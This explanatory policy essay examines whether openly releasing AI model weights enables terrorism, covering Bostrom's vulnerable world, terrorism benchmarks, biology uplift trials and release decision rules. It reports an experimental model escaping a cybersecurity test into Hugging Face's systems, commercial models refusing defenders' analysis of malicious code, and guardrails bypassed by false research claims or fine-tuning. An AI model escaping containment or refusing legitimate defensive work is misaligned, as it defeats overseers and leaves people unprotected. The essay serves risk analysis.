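# Preventing AI-enabled terrorism: agreement among governments and companies before capable models are openly released

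## Open release and the danger from a single attacker

AI developers distribute their models in two main ways. Some keep a model on computers they control and sell access to it over the internet. Others publish the model itself, so that anyone can download, run and change it. For most models this is a business decision, but it becomes a security question when a model could help one person or a small group kill a great many people, for example with a biological weapon. A single company that publishes such a model puts people in every country at risk and cannot undo the release. This is the reason for proposing an agreement on open release, in which governments and companies would decide in advance which models developers may publish and what they must show first.

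### Open and closed models

An AI model consists largely of numbers, called weights. During training, a computer works through an enormous number of examples and adjusts the weights until the model's outputs come close to what the developer wants. The finished weights determine how the model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. The finished weights are stored in a set of files, and anyone who has those files and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's help.

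Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, while people can use a closed model only through a service its developer controls. Bengio and colleagues list seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use, through chat applications and programming interfaces, to releases that include the training data and code. The most important distinction for misuse is whether the weights have left the developer's control.

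Open-weight models are usually not open source, though many people call them that, because most developers withhold the training data and code, and some attach licence conditions. Those conditions do little to prevent misuse. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese military projects used Meta's models even though Meta's licence explicitly forbade it.

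The developer of a closed model can see what people ask it, because every request passes through the developer's machines. The developer can also change the guardrails, the training and filters that should make the model refuse harmful requests, for all users at once, and can withdraw the model from one customer or from everybody. It loses all three powers when it publishes the model's weights, as the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration explained in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). Privacy is one of the attractions of open-weight models. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patient records to anyone, and for the same reason nobody can monitor what a terrorist does with a copy.

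Users sometimes get around the guardrails on closed models, and a thief could steal the weights, although there was no confirmed public case of that by December 2025. A developer's control can also hinder people with good intentions. *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026) describes an example from the summer of 2026, when an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models for download. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so the company used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

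### What happens after publication

A developer normally publishes weights by uploading them to a model repository, a website such as Hugging Face that stores them for download. It can also release them without a repository, as the French company Mistral did with its Mixtral 8x7B model. Mistral used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls, in which users send pieces of a file directly to one another. Either way, each download is a complete working copy that its owner can share.

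People then modify the model, usually by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on new examples. NTIA notes that this takes far less money, computing power and technical knowledge than building a model from scratch. A law firm can fine-tune a model to draft contracts, but someone else can use the same method to remove the model's guardrails and then upload the altered version. Only one person needs the skill to remove the guardrails, because everyone else can download the result.

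Other companies may also begin to host the model. These inference providers run models on their own computers for paying customers, so a user who lacks the hardware can rent it.

Özcan and colleagues say that open-weight models have "no undo button", which is about right. If a developer discovers after release that its model gives serious help with a weapon, it can ask repositories to delete the files. Bengio and colleagues regard this as a significant barrier for casual users, but a motivated person can keep a copy or find one posted elsewhere. The developer can also release a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and an attacker has the strongest reason not to. The developer can sue an attacker for breach of licence only if it can find them.

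Governments and companies can still exert some control over the use of a published model if it is very large or heavily used. Such models tend to run in commercial data centres, whose operators can receive takedown requests, and an attacker with a copy of a huge model still has to find machines to run it on. This control does not extend to the copies themselves, and it should weaken as hardware gets cheaper.

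A developer that holds back a harmless model can publish it a year later, but publishing a dangerous model permanently changes what strangers can do. Developers therefore have to check a model before they publish it. This doesn't prove that they should hold models back, since delay has real drawbacks. The same reasoning leads to staged release, in which a developer gives access to vetted testers first and wider groups later, and publishes the weights last or not at all.

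### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The best-known argument about technologies that would let one person cause mass destruction comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which predates today's AI models. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black one so far more through luck than care.

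The argument rests on Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had needed only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

In the optimistic version of Bostrom's thought experiment, Szilard discovers that a nuclear weapon can be made from simple materials such as glass and batteries. He would want to keep the discovery secret, but to persuade colleagues to stop publishing he would have to tell them why, which would spread the secret. A government could ban nuclear physics, but dismissed physicists would speculate about the reason, and some would guess correctly. Someone who thought the ban was foolish would publish the method on their own initiative.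 After the first cities were destroyed, governments would try to confiscate glass and batteries, searching houses and imposing harsh penalties.

From this comes the hypothesis itself. If technology keeps developing, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Three things define that condition:

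- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing what nearly everyone condemns.
- There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake.
- Human motives vary widely, and they include those of an "apocalyptic residual", people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

The more destructive a weapon is, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilization. Bostrom imagines five semi-skilled people who need a year to build one small nuclear bomb. That would be dreadful, but perhaps not a threat to civilization. If the same year's work gave them a germ that could kill billions from a single release, civilization would probably last only a few years. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda might have tried to make such a weapon, since both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

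The danger from openly released models differs from that of weapons only states can build mainly because many more people could carry out an attack. If *n* people are able to attack and each independently has a small probability *p* of choosing to, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is one in a million, a figure Bostrom uses for illustration, the chance is about 0.0009 per cent with nine capable actors, the number of states that have nuclear weapons. With 100,000 it is nearly 10 per cent, with a million 63 per cent, and with ten million it is a near certainty. Whether an attack happens depends on the least restrained user, so the good character of the average user has almost no bearing on the result.

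When this arithmetic is applied to AI, *n* should count the people who could succeed with the model's help, not everyone who downloads it. That number may be very small if materials and laboratory skill are still hard to acquire. Motive and ability may also not be independent, since people who can finish a long technical project may be less inclined to mass murder than the general population. The important question is how far a release raises *n*, which arithmetic can't determine.

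Changing would-be attackers' motives would do little to reduce the risk from a true black ball. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut that risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows whether devastation would take one attacker or many thousands, so he treats each order of magnitude as roughly equally likely. Halving the number of attackers then helps only if the old number was enough and the new one isn't. A factor of two is about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, which is 5 per cent of a range six orders wide and 10 per cent of a range three orders wide. Halving the number helps more against smaller-scale attacks, since half as many attackers should mean roughly half as many attacks.

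Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The harm at issue in an open release is usually smaller. Most governments would go to great lengths to prevent an attack that killed ten thousand people, though it would fall far below Bostrom's threshold. The case for an agreement on releases therefore requires only the weaker claim that when many people hold a destructive capability, somebody will probably use it, and not Bostrom's full hypothesis.

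### Why deterrence is weak against a lone attacker

The usual response to a dangerous opponent is deterrence, which means convincing them that an attack will fail or do them more harm than good. This works on states because they have cities, armies and governments to lose, and because everyone knows where they are. A person who expects to die in the attack has no reason to fear punishment. Morgan, in *Non-State Actors, Nuclear Next Use, and Deterrence*, expects deeply motivated terrorists to be very hard to deter, even under a strong international legal framework. Bostrom argues that for a sufficiently destructive technology, deterrence would be inadequate even if the police were certain to catch every perpetrator.

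Governments can deter terrorists to some extent. *Deterring the Undeterrable* (Wilner, 2011) argued that they can threaten the people and states who assist an attack, harden the targets, and undermine the political or religious justification for violence. *Conceptualizing Deterrence of Terrorism in the Era of Strategic Competition* (Sin, 2024) reviewed about twenty years of such research and rejected the view that deterrence is the wrong framework. Terrorist organizations care about popularity, legitimacy, cohesion, leaders and safe havens, and each gives a government leverage. The United States could tell Iran, for instance, that it will hold Iran responsible for an attack by Hezbollah. A government may even be able to deter a group from seeking chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons while fighting it by other means.

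Nearly all of these methods work only against an organization, or at least an attacker with helpers. A lone attacker may have no sponsor to threaten, no leader to kill and no public whose approval counts. AI could make this worse by supplying expertise that an attacker would otherwise have to get from accomplices, whom police could have threatened, arrested or turned into informers. The remaining option is denial, which means making the attack harder to carry out, for example by controlling who gets a dangerous model.

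### The main objection to Bostrom

The most serious objection is empirical. In his 2018 reply, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson complains that people keep warning of small groups growing more destructive, through guns, poison, germs or hacking, but nobody has produced a data series that shows it. The reply quotes Anders Sandberg, who plotted an index of weapon lethality over history and found that it rises faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. Per dollar, though, nuclear weapons score level with the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do. Hanson also cites the lawyer's warning that "bad cases make bad law" and cautions that rules written with extreme scenarios in mind may turn out badly.

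The record of past weapons is a good reason not to assume that the danger is already here, but it is weaker as a forecast, since a new weapon could break the pattern. If the need for a skilled support team has kept individuals relatively harmless, as Sandberg's remark suggests, then a machine that can do part of the team's work might change the trend. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

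Other critics mostly object to Bostrom's remedy. Bostrom concludes that a general defence against black balls would require worldwide real-time surveillance and much stronger global governance, and describes a system in which everyone wears a camera and microphone around the neck. Maxwell Tabarrok, in a forum discussion of his essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, argues that such a state would probably do more harm than the threat, and that cheap vaccines and protective equipment could counter a biological threat. Commenters object that Bostrom analyses these measures without endorsing them all things considered, which is fair, although the paper is easy to misread on this point. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, worries that heavy policing would radicalize more people and enlarge the apocalyptic residual. He would rather map dangerous technologies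 in advance and avoid them.

These complaints are much weaker against a rule for a few AI developers than against requiring everyone to wear a camera. One of the narrower measures Bostrom lists closely resembles keeping a model closed. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that DNA synthesis machines would not have to be sold to anyone who wants one. Such controls work only while the dangerous item is scarce, and a model stops being scarce the day it is openly released.

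### Who publishes, and who decides

In late 2026 the strongest open-weight models come mainly from China, and they trail the best closed models by months. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, and *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* (Raschka, 2026) mentions a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Chinese models are also the most popular on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers reach hundreds of competing models. Its five most-used models that month all had open weights and came from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Mistral is Europe's main publisher of open-weight models, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). In the United States, both OpenAI and Meta have released weights.

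With this many publishers, one company's caution guarantees little. Özcan and colleagues point out that one developer can release, with minimal evaluation, a model that another considers too dangerous to publish. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that once capable models are freely available, restrictions on American developers are unlikely to keep the models from malicious people elsewhere.

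Waiting for proof of harm could leave too little time to agree on restrictions. In 2024 NTIA found too little evidence to show either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they never would be, and recommended monitoring. It also admitted that the evidence to justify restrictions might appear only after somebody had built or released a model with the dangerous capability. International agreements can take decades, and Bostrom warns that a working defence could be needed soon after the danger becomes clear, or even before.

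So the practical question is who should have a say before a developer publishes such a model. The candidates include the developer, its own government, rival companies that could release something similar, and the countries whose people would be exposed. The rules also need to specify how many of them must consent, what evidence should persuade them, and what happens when one refuses to take part.

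## Judging how much AI helps terrorists and lone attackers

Before governments and companies restrict open releases, they need some idea of how much AI helps people who want to kill. The evidence is confusing mainly because it covers three different things. Some studies measure what a model can do, such as whether it can explain why a biology experiment failed. Others measure how often a model answers dangerous requests instead of refusing. The third kind of evidence is what attackers have actually done with AI. A capable model may refuse to help, and even if it answers, its instructions may be wrong or the attacker may lack the materials.

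In all three cases the aim is to measure uplift, the help a model gives beyond what the same person could get from ordinary public sources. A chatbot should not repeat an encyclopedia article to a terrorist, but doing so gives no uplift.

Adam Hadley, who runs the British non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, describes a model's capability as the upper limit of the threat, while its guardrails determine how much of that capability reaches the user. Both matter for a closed model, but guardrails matter much less for an open-weight model because attackers can remove them. Anyone judging a proposed open release should therefore look mostly at what the model can do without its guardrails. The model's willingness to answer harmful requests is more useful for judging the risk from casual users.

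### Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark

The most detailed evidence on whether models will help with terrorism comes from Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), which reported pilot results from a benchmark, or standard set of test questions, in July. Hadley's team listed 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism, tested 26 of them and graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models (23 open-weight and four closed). Each question got one answer, without follow-ups, attempts to bypass the guardrails or retries after a refusal. The team also varied whether the user stated a harmful purpose, gave no purpose or claimed to be a researcher.

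About a third of the responses gave real help (32 per cent, according to the German broadcaster DW). To judge this, the researchers used software to run equivalent web searches and collect what a competent person would have found in a similar time, then graded the difference between those results and the model's response. The models refused outright in 57 per cent of cases, and in another 15 per cent they began with a refusal but then supplied the content anyway. Roughly a quarter of the answers that were not full refusals therefore gave no real help, which the refusal rate alone would not have shown.

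When the researchers changed only the stated reason for the requests, from a harmful purpose to research, the models' compliance rose from 17 to 42 per cent. An attacker can easily lie about their purpose, so the higher figure better indicates how often the models would help one. The models should not necessarily have refused all those requests, since real researchers ask the same things and a model that sees only one typed question has little evidence to tell them from attackers.

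The models refused about 80 per cent of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons and getting firearms. Hadley suspects that developers designed the safeguards for the questions they expected.

Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about CBRN weapons or explosives that went beyond public information, and nine gave answers that were accurate and detailed enough to act on. That is worrying, but building a weapon takes far more than one good answer. These counts also combine explosives and pathogens, which differ enormously in difficulty and in how many people they can kill.

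The safest models in the pilot were Anthropic's Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi. China's MiniMax was nearly as safe. Tech Against Terrorism concluded that openness did not separate the safer models from the less safe ones. That holds for models as their developers release them, but the sample also included two open-weight models whose guardrails other people had removed, and these complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests. Falcon3's good score would mean little if someone removed its guardrails too.

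Hadley calls every figure a lower bound, because a real user would persist after a refusal. That is probably true of the models' willingness to help in the areas the team tested. However, the two stripped models raise the average. If every model received the same number of questions, and every compliant answer from those two counted as real help, the other 25 gave real help about 27 per cent of the time, not 32. Each model also answered only about 90 questions, so a gap of a few points between two models could be due to chance. The pilot covered only English text and gave a small model the same weight as a leading one with many more users.

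More importantly, graders judged whether the answers would help, but nobody tried to use them. The one-third figure could therefore overestimate harm as well as underestimate it.

Tech Against Terrorism ran a larger test in the autumn, with more than 130 models and hundreds of requests. Three in five models failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. A model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 or gave a single complete, specific answer on a mass-casualty subject. This standard is strict, because a model that gave such an answer to one mass-casualty request in a hundred would have a 95 per cent chance of failing a test containing 300 of them.

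It is also unclear which models failed. Anadolu Ajansı's *Güvenlik önlemleri kaldırılan 5 yapay zeka modelinden 3'ü terörle ilgili testleri geçemedi*, a Turkish report on the same research, attributes the failures to models whose guardrails had been removed. In its example, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B fell from 97 points to about 3. If that is correct, the three-in-five figure shouldn't be used as evidence about ordinary chatbots. The drop in Llama's score is more useful for deciding on open release, because it shows that a good score before release may not hold once someone removes the guardrails.

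Safeguards on closed models can fail too. On 18 November the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's investigative agency, reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators asked. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, says the plans included mass-casualty bombings and strikes on the electrical grid. Keeping a model closed therefore doesn't by itself prevent it from helping terrorists, but it does let the developer fix a weakness once somebody finds it.

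### What attackers have done with AI

Tech Against Terrorism also tracks real incidents. By July 2026 it had recorded more than 30 public cases in which AI served as an "operational assistant" in terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools, and the organization links them to more than 70 deaths.

"Linked" is broader than "caused", though people who quote the figure often treat them as the same. It can cover an attacker who asked a chatbot for something they could have found elsewhere in a minute, one whom a chatbot encouraged, and one who would have failed without a chatbot's answer. Only in the last case is it clear that the deaths would not have happened without AI.

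In the known cases, it is hard to tell whether attackers merely used AI or became more capable because of it, which is known as uplift. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports Tech Against Terrorism's finding that an Al-Qaeda-aligned cell used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the deadly explosion at Delhi's Red Fort in November 2025. To establish uplift, an investigator would need to know what the cell asked, whether the answers were right, whether its members followed them and what else they had read.

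SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* reports from court records that a 16-year-old in Finland used ChatGPT for nearly four months to research a stabbing, then injured three classmates in May 2025. The conversations might have sustained a plan that the boy would otherwise have dropped, but he didn't need technical advice to stab someone. Jaswant Singh Chail, whom police arrested at Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, had talked to a chatbot "girlfriend" about his plan to kill the Queen. Those conversations might also have sustained his plan. If the chatbot contributed anything, it was encouragement, which a test of dangerous knowledge wouldn't detect.

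The tracker probably misses cases. Prosecutions come months or years after the crime, and a model running on an attacker's own computer leaves no record with any company. The tracker could also make AI look more important than it is. As chatbots become as common as search engines, more attackers will have used one, whether or not it helped. A rising count would be strong evidence of help from AI only if attacks also became more frequent, deadlier or more technically difficult than the attackers' backgrounds would predict.

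The best evidence about an organization's use of AI comes from Nigeria. Juelich interviewed former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram in 2025 and 2026, and they said the group had begun using AI years earlier. *The Handler Was the App*, a blog post by dexteringram, reports that the study drew on 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram and a rival faction. In one episode the post retells, a fighter described to an AI the group's motorcycles and an obstacle the riders had to clear. The AI gave him steps for clearing it, and the riders trained and then took a base.

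These are former members' recollections, and nobody can check most of them. They are still better evidence of usefulness than a chat log, because they describe fighters acting on the advice and succeeding. But they concern an armed group in an ordinary war. Chat logs and interviews have not settled whether AI can help an amateur make a weapon of mass destruction.

### Trials with novices in biology

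A controlled trial can directly measure how much AI helps people with a task. Researchers randomly assign people to use either AI and the internet or the internet alone, give both groups the same tasks, and compare the results. Biology has attracted the most attention because a pathogen can spread from a single release.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports the most realistic trial to date, held in a physical laboratory between June and August 2025. Hong and colleagues gave 153 people with little experience tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. On the main measure, 5.2 per cent of the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet group, or about four people against five. The difference is well within chance, so the trial found no significant effect on this measure.

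The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The difference was clearest in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group, but even that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the data, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI hindered people, to 2.62.

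This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists, but it does not rule out a smaller uplift. Only nine people across both groups finished, so the trial would probably have missed an effect even if AI had doubled the true completion rate. Small gains can also compound. If each of three independent steps became 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole sequence would become about 2.7 times as likely to succeed.

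The effect is much larger for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a plausible range of 2.63 to 6.87. Scores for experts with only the internet were available on four of the sets, and novices with AI beat them on three. The models often did better alone than novices did using them, so the novices were not getting all the help available. About 90 per cent of participants reported little trouble getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

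Anthropic's small 2025 trial of its model Claude Opus 4 had a similar result. People with the model scored about two and a half times as high on written plans for acquiring a biological weapon as people with only the internet. Anthropic said it could not rule out that the model gave significant help to people with basic technical training, and released it with stricter protections.

The two kinds of result are consistent if hands-on skill is the bottleneck. AI can tell a novice what to do, but the novice still has to notice when a culture looks wrong and do the work carefully. This is somewhat reassuring, but less so every year, because the models in the laboratory trial are now old. Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones, so anyone can now download a stronger model than the participants had.

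These trials also leave out much of what an attacker would have to do. The participants had a working laboratory, while an attacker would have to buy equipment and materials without attracting attention, then produce and release a dangerous agent without being killed by it. These steps make a real attack harder than the trials. But participants had only a few weeks and no great reason to persist, whereas a dedicated attacker might spend years. Novices may also be the wrong people to test, because the most dangerous user might be someone with a biology degree who has most of the skills and needs help with the rest.

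### Efficiency or transformation?

In May 2026, Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin, security researchers at Coventry University, made the best recent case for doubting how much AI helps terrorists. They accept that terrorists use AI and that it saves them time when they write and translate propaganda and research targets, but argue that it has not changed what terrorists can do or transformed the threat.

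The three researchers argue that terrorists tend to want tools that are cheap, easy to get, reliable and simple to adapt. In the 1970s the Provisional IRA found that a pocket timer for reminding motorists when their parking ran out also worked well in bombs. More recently attackers have favoured knives and vehicles. Terrorist groups rarely work at the frontier of science, and those that tried have mostly failed. Al-Qaeda put significant resources into chemical, biological and radiological weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s but has yet to show a serious operational capability. The researchers add that nobody has yet shown a workable path from a chatbot's answer to a previously unknown method of attack.

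They also point to earlier false alarms. Politicians warned of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction before the invasion of Iraq and later warned of terrorist cyberattacks, yet no one can confidently attribute a single destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organization. Governments that devote money and attention to imagined disasters have less of both for ordinary counterterrorism.

Hadley agrees with nearly all of this but draws the opposite conclusion. Hadley argues that an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, running on a private computer, is close to an ideal terrorist tool by the sceptics' own criteria. It is cheap, simple, adaptable and hard to detect, and no company can monitor its use or suspend the user's account. Hadley also thinks the sceptics are wrong to look for a single disclosure that turns a harmless person into a bomb-maker. Over a long exchange, a model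 can correct a mistake, settle a doubt and keep the person going, and the effects of this help accumulate.

Hadley is right about adoption. If terrorists prefer convenient tools, they will use models stripped of their safeguards, at least those small enough to run on hardware they can get. But wide adoption doesn't show that these models let them do anything new. Millions of people could use one without any of them producing a pathogen, and the failure of Al-Qaeda's programme suggests that it lacked more than knowledge.

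The distinction between efficiency and transformation is also less clear than it sounds. If a project needs five skilled people and AI does the work of four, the gain in efficiency makes the project feasible for one person. Bostrom's argument depends on this kind of change in how many people are able to attack. The past failures that sceptics cite come from a period when attackers had to find skilled collaborators.

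There is also little research behind either view. The sceptics cite a systematic review that found 28 suitable studies of AI and terrorism. Only one of these discussed how easier access to information benefits terrorists, and only in passing. With so little research, the lack of evidence that AI will transform terrorism is a weak reason to rule it out. Broader reviews tend to take a middle position. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects an effect that is "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Broekaert and Clarke, who reject both panic and complacency, think the technologies most useful to scattered jihadist networks are those that make an attack easier to plan and prepare.

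### Conventional attacks are likelier

Much of the discussion of AI and terrorism concerns pathogens, poisons and cyberattacks, but the known cases mostly involve bombs, blades and ordinary fighting. Tech Against Terrorism complains that governments' reviews of new models target cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear risks and treat terrorism as secondary. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) recommends that AI companies give conventional threats similar importance to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and hire people who understand terrorism.

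The next AI-assisted attack is probably much more likely to be a bombing or a stabbing than a plague. Conventional attacks need less skill, use materials that people can get, and already happen every year. Even a small improvement in planning would apply to many plots.

It is less clear that this supports an agreement on open release. Anyone can already download models that help plan conventional attacks, and closed models sometimes help too. The marginal risk of releasing another model, meaning the risk it adds to that from existing models and tools, is small, and holding it back would prevent few such attacks. Better guardrails, good police work and quick reports from AI companies about suspicious users would probably prevent more. A release agreement would be most useful where no public model yet gives serious help and a single successful attack would kill very many people, which is mainly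 true of biological attacks.

So the most likely danger may not be the one that most justifies an agreement. A government could reasonably spend most of its counterterrorism budget on the most likely danger and still sign an agreement because of the other.

### A rough estimate of the risk

A simple calculation shows why a very unlikely event could justify so much trouble. Expected deaths per year are roughly

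*people with the motive × share whom the model enables × deaths from a success.*

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) similarly splits the risk of catastrophic terrorism into how often people attempt attacks, how often they succeed and how much harm they cause. It concludes that more wars involving smaller powers would probably raise the expected harm, with the most confidence about the effect on the success rate.

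In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, published the best-known estimates of the harm from releasing open-weight models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He guesses that, compared with a world that has no such releases and good guardrails on closed models, these releases would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic like COVID-19 by "somewhat more than 0.1%". Taking COVID-19's toll as about 30 million deaths, he arrives at roughly 100,000 expected deaths a year, "with a lot of uncertainty".

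The stated numbers do not produce the estimate of 100,000 deaths. A 0.1 per cent chance of 30 million deaths gives 30,000 expected deaths. Reaching 100,000 would require a chance of about 0.33 per cent, or an average pandemic much worse than COVID-19. Greenblatt says that rare, extreme outcomes account for much of the risk, which may explain the gap.

Greenblatt gives only the combined chance, without separate figures for how many people have the motive and what share of them a model would enable. For illustration, suppose that 100 people a year would seriously try, and that the model would turn failure into success for one in 30,000 of them. Multiplying the two gives the 0.33 per cent. The table then changes one input at a time.

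| People who would try each year | Share whom the model enables | Deaths from one success | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 30,000 | 30 million | 100,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 30,000 | 30 million | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 30,000 | 30 million | 1,000,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 30,000 | 15 million | 50,000 |

The estimate is a product of its inputs, so most of its uncertainty comes from the input people know least about. The death toll can at least be based on a real pandemic. There is hardly any evidence on how many people would try, and ten and 1,000 are both defensible guesses. The estimate therefore ranges from 10,000 to a million even if the other two inputs are held fixed. Greenblatt also says that his estimate depends heavily on the number of at least slightly competent bioterrorists.

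One reason to guess low is that very few people may really want to maximize deaths. A commenter on Greenblatt's essay recalled a contest in which the security expert Bruce Schneier collected ideas for attacks that would do great damage with few resources. Terrorists could have tried many of them but have not. Greenblatt partly agrees, but worries that the number of such people could jump if a first, widely reported attack inspires imitators, as mass shootings have in the United States.

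The share of would-be attackers whom the model enables to succeed is almost as uncertain, and it is the input that a release decision changes. No trial could measure it directly, because an experiment with 153 people can't detect an effect that turns one failure in 30,000 into a success, and would-be attackers would never volunteer. Developers and governments will have to infer it from capability tests and from evidence about how much a lack of hands-on skill and materials still holds people back.

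Waiting to see whether such a pandemic occurs will not settle the matter quickly either. At Greenblatt's figure of 0.33 per cent a year, there is about a 97 per cent chance that ten years pass without one. Someone who believes that figure and someone who thinks the risk is zero should therefore both expect ten years without one.

Whether a developer should publish a model depends on more than the estimated death toll. Greenblatt thinks that open models at this level would probably still do more good than harm, because they help outside researchers study how to keep much more powerful AI under control. People who worry less about losing control of such AI, or who doubt that outside researchers make much use of the largest open models, will reach a different conclusion from the same estimate. Better screening of synthetic DNA orders would lower the death toll by reducing the number of people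 a model could enable to carry out an attack.

### The Belfer Center's predictions

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 2026), by a group of researchers including Stephen Casper and Antonia Juelich, makes nine falsifiable predictions about the first major cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack to use AI. Casper, a computer scientist, told Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, that the group counts an attack as major if it kills or seriously injures over 50 people, or does at least $1 billion of damage.

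First, Casper expects the harm to come from a biological, chemical or cyber attack, the kinds that AI companies and government testers already worry about. A bombing that killed 60 people, and that the attackers could not have carried out without a chatbot, would count against this only if the prediction covers all terrorism. The paper is about cyber, biological and chemical attacks, so the prediction may be limited to those. The broader prediction is the useful one for a government deciding where to look, and the record so far gives some reason to doubt it.

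Casper also expects that the attacker will probably have used either an open-weight model or a leading closed model with poor guardrails. Few outcomes would prove this wrong. It would be wrong if the attacker had used a closed model with good guardrails, or had stolen or built a model. But if a closed model's guardrails had failed, critics would be tempted to call them poor for that reason alone. To make the prediction testable, somebody would have to grade the guardrails of the main closed models before an attack, and say how much the AI must have contributed for the attack to count as AI-enabled.

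Predicting how often attackers use open-weight models rather than closed ones would be more informative for deciding on an agreement about open release. The case for such an agreement would weaken if the first few major attacks all relied on closed models, and would become much stronger if the attackers had used an open-weight model, stripped of its safeguards, to do something no closed model would have helped with. Investigators would have to allow for a bias toward finding closed-model use, since they can ask a company for its records, but evidence about a downloaded model may exist only on the attacker's computer.

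## Choosing a decision rule for release

If several developers have trained models of similar ability and each decides alone whether to publish its weights, they will release too often, even if all of them want what is best for the world. One publication is enough to make the capability public, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic developer, however many others hold back. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem.

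The unilateralist's curse resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 and reportedly thought they could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits but had not. The rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland.

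### The arithmetic of deciding alone

If a release would be harmful and each of *n* developers independently misjudges it as safe with probability *p*, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The same formula gives the chance that at least one of many possible attackers strikes. With nine developers and a *p* of 0.1, the chance that the harmful model becomes public is 1 − 0.9^9, or 61 per cent, even though each developer is right nine times out of ten.

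When the nine developers vote and follow the majority, the harmful release goes ahead only if at least five of them make the mistake. The chance of that is about 0.09 per cent, or one in 1,100.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg calculate *p*, the chance that a developer wrongly judges a harmful release to be beneficial, by treating each developer's estimate as the release's true value plus a random error. If the net harm equals one standard deviation of that error, each developer misjudges the release about 16 per cent of the time, and with four developers there is an even chance that at least one publishes. If the harm is much larger than the typical error, hardly any developer misjudges it. The unilateralist's curse is therefore worst when developers are very unsure how much harm to expect, and reasonable estimates of the deaths from a dangerous open release can differ a hundredfold.

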